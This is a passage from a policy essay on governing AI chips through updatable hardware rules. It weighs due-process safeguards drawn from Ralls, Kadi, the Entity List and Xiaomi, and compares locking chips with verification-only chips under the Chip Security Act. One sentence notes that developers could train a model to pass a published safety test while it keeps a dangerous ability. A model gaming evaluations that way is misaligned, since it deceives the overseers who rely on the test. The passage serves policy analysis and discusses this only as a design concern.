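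Her remedies suit chips fairly well. She recommends an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision. A guarantee processor could give the owner a signed statement that it had applied version 17 of the cap, counted 1.02 × 10^26 operations, and stopped the run for exceeding the limit of 10^26. The owner could then dispute the count or the version. She also wants independent experts to test each new version on invented cases with known answers. At hearings, she wants officials to explain in detail why they relied on the computer.

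Citron would not automate decisions that need judgment, such as those where the law says an official "may" act or where people can plead special circumstances. By this test, a cap on operations could be automated, but a person should decide whether a customer is too suspicious to have chips and give signed reasons.

### What Ralls won

Courts have also dealt with secret evidence and national security, which would come up in most disputes over chip licenses. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. One was near a naval base where drone pilots train. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted work at the sites that summer. On September 28 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls had met officials and submitted evidence, but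 it never saw the evidence against it.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (July 2014) that the government must tell a company about an action against it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government may keep classified evidence secret. The judges found a violation even though they were unsure whether a better procedure would have changed the president's decision. Squire Patton Boggs' *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) notes that no American appeals court had ruled this way before on a national security review of a foreign purchase.

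Ralls gained less than this suggests. The president's order stayed in force while CFIUS reconsidered. The trial judge refused to let Ralls sell the $6 million of assets for $50,000, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reports that the government had not changed its mind by the time it handed over documents in late 2014. The two sides settled in 2015 on undisclosed terms. That November, Martin (2015) reported in *CFIUS* that the committee would let Ralls sell the projects to an investor.

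The settlement also left open whether CFIUS could issue orders without the president. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* argues that the committee could therefore keep threatening companies with orders during negotiations. It adds that neither court showed interest in questioning the security judgment itself. A chip licensing office would have the same advantage over companies that needed it to renew their licenses.

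Courts normally refuse to judge an order that is no longer in force, but the D.C. Circuit made an exception for the committee's own order against Ralls, which had lasted only 57 days. It did so because Ralls could reasonably expect similar treatment again and because the court assumes that nobody can litigate an action all the way to the Supreme Court in under two years. Eight successive three-month rulesets would expire in that time. Without this exception, a government could escape review by replacing each disputed ruleset before a court reached it.

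### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets to carry out the UN sanctions, without showing him the evidence or giving him a hearing. In September 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze but left it in place for three months so officials could correct the procedure. They sent him a short summary of reasons and froze his assets again.

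Kadi won a second time in 2010. The UN committee removed his name in October 2012, eleven years after listing him, and the Court of Justice rejected the last appeals in July 2013. The court required the authorities to support at least one of their reasons with evidence, and they had not. If they withheld secret evidence even from the judges, the judges had to decide without it. This is stricter than the American approach, because in Europe the government loses if it cannot prove its case without the secret evidence.

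The Security Council created an Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests to leave the al-Qaeda sanctions list. The Ombudsperson collects information for about four months, discusses the case with the person for about two more, and reports to the committee. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member votes to keep it or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. Most decided requests, including Kadi's, have ended in removal. But the Ombudsperson cannot force governments to share secret evidence, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that the process still fell short of judicial protection.

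### Getting on and off the Entity List

The US Entity List names foreign organizations to which exporters may not send controlled American goods without a license. It is the closest existing model for denying chips to particular companies, and it gives those affected the least procedure. A committee of officials from several departments adds an organization by majority vote if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organization threatens national security or foreign policy. Removal requires a unanimous vote. The organization usually learns of its listing from a notice in the Federal Register, which gives a sentence or two of reasons. It can request removal in writing, but the regulations allow no appeal to a higher official if the committee refuses.

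Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the ordinary law on challenging agencies in court. Wang, writing about the Ralls case, calls this a judicial review ban. Companies can still argue that an official broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded the law, but they rarely win. Changji Esquel, a textile maker listed in July 2020 over alleged forced labor, sued to suspend its listing and lost on appeal two years later. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, got off the list in March 2017, about a year after it was added, by pleading guilty to breaking sanctions and paying heavy penalties.

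The phone maker Xiaomi did much better against a different blacklist. The Defense Department labeled it a Chinese military company in January 2021, which would have stopped Americans from buying its shares. Because the ordinary law on judicial review applied, a judge could examine the department's reasons, which included the company's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. The judge found these reasons too weak and suspended the designation 57 days after the department made it. Both blacklists concerned Chinese companies and national security, so the different law on review probably explains much of the difference in results.

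### The cost of waiting for a decision

If any of these cases had involved 10,000 idle chips at $2 an hour each, the owner would have lost $20,000 an hour while waiting for an answer.

| Time until a decision | Example | Cost of 10,000 idle chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | An emergency hearing | $1.4 million |
| 23 days | Anthropic's first court order against the Pentagon in 2026 | $11 million |
| 30 days | A fast appeal | $14.4 million |
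| 57 days | Xiaomi's suspension order | $27 million |
| 1 year | ZTE's removal from the Entity List | $175 million |
| 655 days | Ralls' appeal | $314 million |
| Almost 7 years | Kadi's first victory | $1.2 billion |

At $30,000 each, the 10,000 chips would cost $300 million. An owner who waited as long as Ralls did would lose more than that, and the chips would be out of date by then.

For an ordinary rule change, the approvers can hear objections first with little burden on owners. Announcing a lower cap 30 days ahead might tempt developers to rush training runs through before it takes effect, but a month is probably too short for most of them to train a new frontier model from scratch.

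An update that must act within minutes, as Dalrymple's ten-minute schedule would allow, leaves no time for a hearing first. In similar emergencies, American judges can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side, but it normally lasts at most 14 days, and they can extend it once. An emergency chip rule could likewise expire after three days, restoring the old rules, unless a judge who had heard both sides approved an extension. A company that the rule had stopped by mistake would then lose $1.4 million instead of $14.4 million.

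If the judges could not meet within three days, or needed longer to examine a dangerous model, the rule would end while the danger remained. The approvers could allow more time but pay owners for mistaken blocks from the fourth day on. If one block in ten were mistaken, a 30-day case would cost them $1.3 million on average. That is little for governments that fear a catastrophe, but perhaps enough to make them hurry.

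Compensation also changes the result of the three-factor test. In Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the claim to a hearing before a loss rests on the idea that a hearing afterward cannot give full relief. Payment would give a cloud company nearly full relief, but it could not restore an election campaign's lost month.

### Public rules with secret test questions

People can't appeal against a rule unless they know what it is. Dalrymple wants chips to limit computing only under "transparently disclosed policies", with no secret way to shut down an owner's work. He makes an exception for confidential data used in evaluations, such as tests of whether a model can attack computer networks.

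There are good reasons for this exception. Developers could train a model to pass a published test while it kept the dangerous ability, and some questions about weapons or hacking are themselves dangerous to publish. Citron, who generally favors open code, suggested that officials might similarly withhold test details from contractors who write government software, so that the contractors could not write programs just to pass.

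A developer whose model fails a secret test cannot check whether the test was fair. For example, a public rule might require every new model to score below 20% on a hacking test. Officials could write questions that one company's model answers well, which would make it fail, and the rule would still look neutral. American courts would probably let the government withhold the questions if they were classified.

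In a fair compromise, the approvers would publish the passing score, the purpose of the test and the names of those who chose it. They could publish a hash of the questions in advance, so that they could not secretly change the questions after seeing a particular model. An independent examiner could read the questions and check them for bias. If the approvers refused the examiner access, under the European approach the judge would ignore the test result. The approvers could release old questions after replacing them, unless the questions were still dangerous.

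Dalrymple's requirement has a larger gap. A published rule that no chip may run without a license satisfies it, because the policy is open. But an owner could read that rule and still not know why the office refused to renew its license. Publishing the rules is enough for a cap that the chip applies mechanically. If officials decide case by case, they also need to give reasons for each refusal.

### An appeal against several governments

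When several governments sign a rule, an owner affected by it may have no court in which to challenge them all. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require several states' approval for each large new training run. Suppose an Indian developer needs signatures from three of five states, and only two agree. Indian courts could not hear a case against the other three governments, because states are generally immune from each other's courts for official acts. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012, in a dispute over German war crimes in Italy. The International Court itself hears only cases between states, so India would have to bring the case, and could do so only against governments that had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

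The developer could sue all three refusing governments at once, each in its own courts. If each suit independently had a 30% chance of success, the developer would have a 66% chance of winning at least one and so getting the third signature. If all five states had to approve, the developer would need to win all three suits, and the chance of that would be 2.7%.

Governments that act through a joint body can be harder to sue. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear complaints against France, Germany and Norway over the conduct of peacekeepers in Kosovo, because it attributed that conduct to the United Nations.

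Kadi avoided this problem by challenging the EU regulation that carried out the UN's decision. The banks that held his money followed European law, so European judges could remove the legal basis for the freeze. A governed chip checks only signatures, so even if a court declared a ruleset unlawful throughout its country, every chip there would still enforce it until enough approvers signed a new one. The court could at best order its own government to sign or refuse to sign, which helps only if that government's signature would decide the outcome.

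The agreement that created the rules could instead set up its own tribunal and give it a signing key. The tribunal could issue temporary licenses that restored what an owner was allowed to do before a disputed decision, but it could not raise the training cap. Anyone who stole the key would gain only that limited power. The Ombudsperson's voting rule would suit the tribunal's final decisions, which would stand unless every approver voted to reject them. But the Ombudsperson's timetable would be too slow, since about eight months of idle time would cost the owner of 10,000 chips $115 million.

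States might agree to such a tribunal and then disable it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. If a chip tribunal's judges stayed in office until replaced, no approver could close it by refusing to fill a seat.

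## Chips that report but cannot block

The strongest general response to the dangers of updatable rules is to build verification-only chips, which can report on their use but cannot block it. Owners would not need emergency appeals, because nobody could stop their chips. If regulators dislike what a chip reports, or get no report, they have to act through people, for example by sending inspectors, going to court or refusing to approve the next sale.

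### Which dangers go away

| Danger | With a verification-only chip | What is left of it |
|---|---|---|
| Refused or missed renewals | Disappears | Missing reports may count against the owner |
| Faulty updates | Shrinks | False reports and the inquiries that follow |
| Hijacked updates | Shrinks | Forged reports and spying |
| Complex rules | Shrinks | The measuring code must still be correct |
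| Function creep | Stays | New facts to report are easy to add |
| Pressure on other countries | Shrinks | Refusal of new chips, repairs and software |
| Misuse at home | Shrinks | Officials learn more about who computes what |
| Entrenchment | Shrinks | Sales conditions can outlast their reason |
| Unfair procedure | Shrinks | A seller can refuse a customer without a hearing |

If every approver lost its signing key on the same day, verification-only chips would keep computing, and the worst result would be a gap in the reports. If the law requiring the reports were repealed, owners could stop sending them, and no approver could prevent this by withholding a signature.

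Spying could get worse, however, because a chip that sends reports needs a way to send data out, so it cannot rely on a data diode that only lets data in. Reports about past training runs could be carried out on a disk that the owner inspects first, but location checks usually need a live exchange with a server.

Chips that can report but not block are still open to function creep. Singapore's contact-tracing app did not block anyone's activity, but its data still reached the police. An update could make a chip that reports its location also report who its owner's customers are, and most owners might not notice because no work would stop.

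The main drawback of a verification-only chip is weaker enforcement. Aarne and Petrie explain that verification works only if the owner fears punishment. A smuggled chip can stop reporting and keep working, whereas a chip that enforces rules would block forbidden work wherever it was. But good records make it harder for a government to hide chips in a secret data center by claiming they went missing, because that claim is believable only if chips regularly go missing. Secretly trained models are also hard to sell, because releasing one would reveal that its developer had trained it without reporting it.

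To punish owners who stop reporting, officials have to know who owns each chip. Aarne and Petrie would register the chips and send inspectors to check them at random. They note that chips able to enforce the rules themselves could reduce or remove the need to track owners. If chips can only report, officials therefore have to watch owners more closely.

### How an update could turn a reporter into an enforcer

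The case for verification-only chips depends on their being unable to block, but on a full flexHEG only software limits the chip to reporting. A single signed update could make a guarantee processor that only signs reports start withholding data.

Four hardware choices would prevent most of this:

- **The reporter sits beside the data path.** On a fiber-optic cable, a splitter can divert part of the light to the reporter while the rest travels on. The reporter has no transmitter on that cable, so no update could make it stop or alter the traffic. A sensor that measures power consumption is also read-only.
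- **The reporter has no control lines.** It must not be connected to the chip's power supply, clock or reset signal. The chip also must not wait for the reporter's approval when it starts.
- **Tampering ends the reports and nothing else.** The flexHEG enclosure may blow fuses that disable the chip. A verification-only design needs to erase only the reporter's signing key.
- **The owner can refuse updates to the main chip.** The chipmaker's own firmware already controls the chip and could add a lock. Updates must therefore have no expiry date that forces owners to install them.

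A buyer can check wiring more easily than software that changes every few months. If the design included a hidden control line, every board would have it, and taking one apart would be enough to find it. If only a few boards were secretly altered, the buyer would need to inspect a random sample to find them.

The safest wiring uses a splitter to send the reporting chip a copy of the data, so the chip cannot block traffic, but this also gives the weakest proof that the chip's reports are complete. A processor that all data must pass through receives everything, whereas an owner can run a second cable around a splitter, or encrypt the traffic so that the reporting chip can measure only its volume. Inspectors would have to seal the cables or watch the room.

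Read-only wiring has an advantage when rival blocs build governance hardware for each other's chips. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each has a reason to build one that the other cannot get around. They advise against doing the same with the guarantee processor, because one bloc could hide a flaw in the license mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips. That objection does not apply to a read-only reporter, which has no license mechanism, but the fear of spying remains.

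Even if a chip can only send reports, other machines can use those reports to block some uses of it. For example, a company could encrypt its AI model and release the key only to chips that send a valid report. Without the key, a chip's owner could not run the model.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify where AI chips are, but it would not require the chips to block anything. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism on exported chips that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The 2025 version gave it 180 days.

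The mechanism need not be on the chip. The department chooses from about four options, including periodic visits to the buyer's site. The best-known option is ping-based location verification, in which a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to reply. A signal can travel at most 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away.

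The department would also have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and could require them up to two years after that. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and a stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030.

Exporters would have to tell the department whenever a mechanism still fails, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. This is broader than a duty to report evidence of smuggling, so a broken network link could put an honest customer under suspicion. Another section would let the department keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

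The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, answers the bill's critics in *The Chip Security Act* by arguing that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. Under the clause it quotes, the bill may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofencing mechanism is a location lock.

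The clause would keep the department from using this law to demand a kill switch, including as one of the stronger mechanisms. It would not stop a chipmaker from adding one or the government from asking for one under another law. The fund was quoting the bill as it stood before the committee's March version, so the wording could change before enactment.

The Chip Security Act's chances improved sharply on December 3, when Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that leaders expected to release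 the text within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but a related chip measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from last year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

### Nvidia, its trade group and the bill's critics

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025, shortly after China's internet regulator questioned the company about the H20 chip. In the post, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Nvidia accepts software that reports on a chip if the feature is optional and the user controls it, so compulsory reporting is harder to reconcile with its stated principle.

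Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately confirmed it could do what the bill would require. "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but in technical discussions the company's reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) reprints the remarks). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. This is modest evidence because it comes from one supporter of the bill.

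The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Both positions may be honest, because a company can know how to build something that nobody has tried worldwide. The CAIS Action Fund points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. It complains that the industry opposes deployment, then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. A large trial during the bill's first year would resolve most of these doubts.

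The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, makes a different objection in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026). It argues that location checks would create two new targets for attackers. One is the secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that holds its identity keys and shields customers' data. Opening a network path to it could expose that data. The other is the network of 39 to 500 servers that would send the pings. Attackers could flood these servers with traffic or deceive them by manipulating delays.

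The argument about the enclave is stronger. The CAIS Action Fund replies that modern chips can already prove their identity to outsiders through the same channels, so the extra exposure may be small. But a flaw in the new firmware would be next to the chip's most valuable secrets.

Attacks on the servers that check chips' locations would do less harm if the chips could only report. An attacker who slows a chip's replies can only make it look farther away, so a smuggler could not use delays to make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near a server in Singapore. The smuggler would instead need to copy the chip's key to a device in Singapore. A flood of traffic could stop thousands of chips that had not been smuggled from confirming their location. The Commerce Department would then receive many reports, but the chips would keep running, whereas the same attack on a location lock would stop them.

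Pings also locate chips only roughly. The CAIS Action Fund expects them to place a chip within about 50 miles. CSET estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The same article notes that the method cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass every check.

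### Reports as a condition of sale

A seller can still have power over buyers even if its chips cannot block use. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location-reporting tool, was optional when the company introduced it in 2025 (Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). According to Voltgrid News, a new requirement makes the tool a condition of purchase for foreign neoclouds, which are cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to companies that declined.

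Companies can feel pressure to adopt a reporting tool even when nobody threatens to switch off their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, as saying that the company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approved.

Other conditions go beyond location. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). It also reportedly demands customer lists from neoclouds before allocating chips, and can take chips back if a data center falls behind schedule (Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*). Nvidia has not published these terms, so a refused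 customer would have even less basis for an appeal than a company on the Entity List.

Refusing to sell a company more chips still puts much less pressure on it than locking the chips it has. If a seller refuses to supply a cloud company that owns 10,000 chips, those chips keep working. If competitors double their computing power every year, the company's computing power relative to theirs will fall to half its original level after one year and a quarter after two. If its chips instead needed a license that was not renewed, they would all stop working within 90 days.

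The November rule on remote access gives foreign data centers that already supply more than the permitted computing power to Chinese companies until February 17, 2027, to comply, 90 days after the rule took effect. A data center that misses the date faces penalties, but its chips keep running while it argues with the government.

Support for reporting may also lead to support for locks. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced chips, verified before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Volokh's "enforcement need" would predict such a bill, though it is only one lawmaker's plan. If thousands of chips stop reporting, officials will have a strong argument for chips that stop working when their reports stop.

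### Whether governments will control AI chips anyway

Aarne and Petrie defend joint signing by arguing that governments will seek control over AI chips anyway, so a mechanism shared by several countries is the lesser risk. The same argument supports transparent reporting chips, if they can satisfy governments that would otherwise demand locks.

The argument assumes that controls will come whatever chip designers do. American policy since 2022 makes this plausible, but nearly all of its controls concern who may buy or rent chips, and no government yet controls how chips may compute once they are in use. The US government also dropped the AI Diffusion rule. The Clipper chip failed because buyers had alternatives, though buyers of the best AI chips have fewer.

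It also assumes that the better mechanism will replace the worse one. The CAIS Action Fund expects location tracking to let the United States sell more freely to allies, because officials could see where the chips went. So far the controls have accumulated. In the same month that Nvidia made its tool compulsory, the government added license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Rudometkin complained that honest customers there, who had already passed screening, now face a new layer of compliance. The Commerce Department could bring about what the fund expects by dropping the license requirement for data centers that report their chips' locations.

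Fleet Intelligence is open source, so outsiders can examine it, but one company decides who must use it and one government audits the records. A rival government has little reason to trust a reporting system it had no part in designing. Beijing has already denounced the plan to put the chip bills into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

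Finally, a ready-made mechanism might make governments more likely to control chips in use. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they will impose crude controls, which would do 10 units of harm, so the expected harm is 6. A transparent mechanism would do 4 units of harm. If it always replaced the crude controls, it would be the better choice even if its existence made control certain, because the expected harm would be 4. If it replaced them only half the time, control would do 7 units of harm on average, and the mechanism would make things worse if it raised the chance of control above about 86%.
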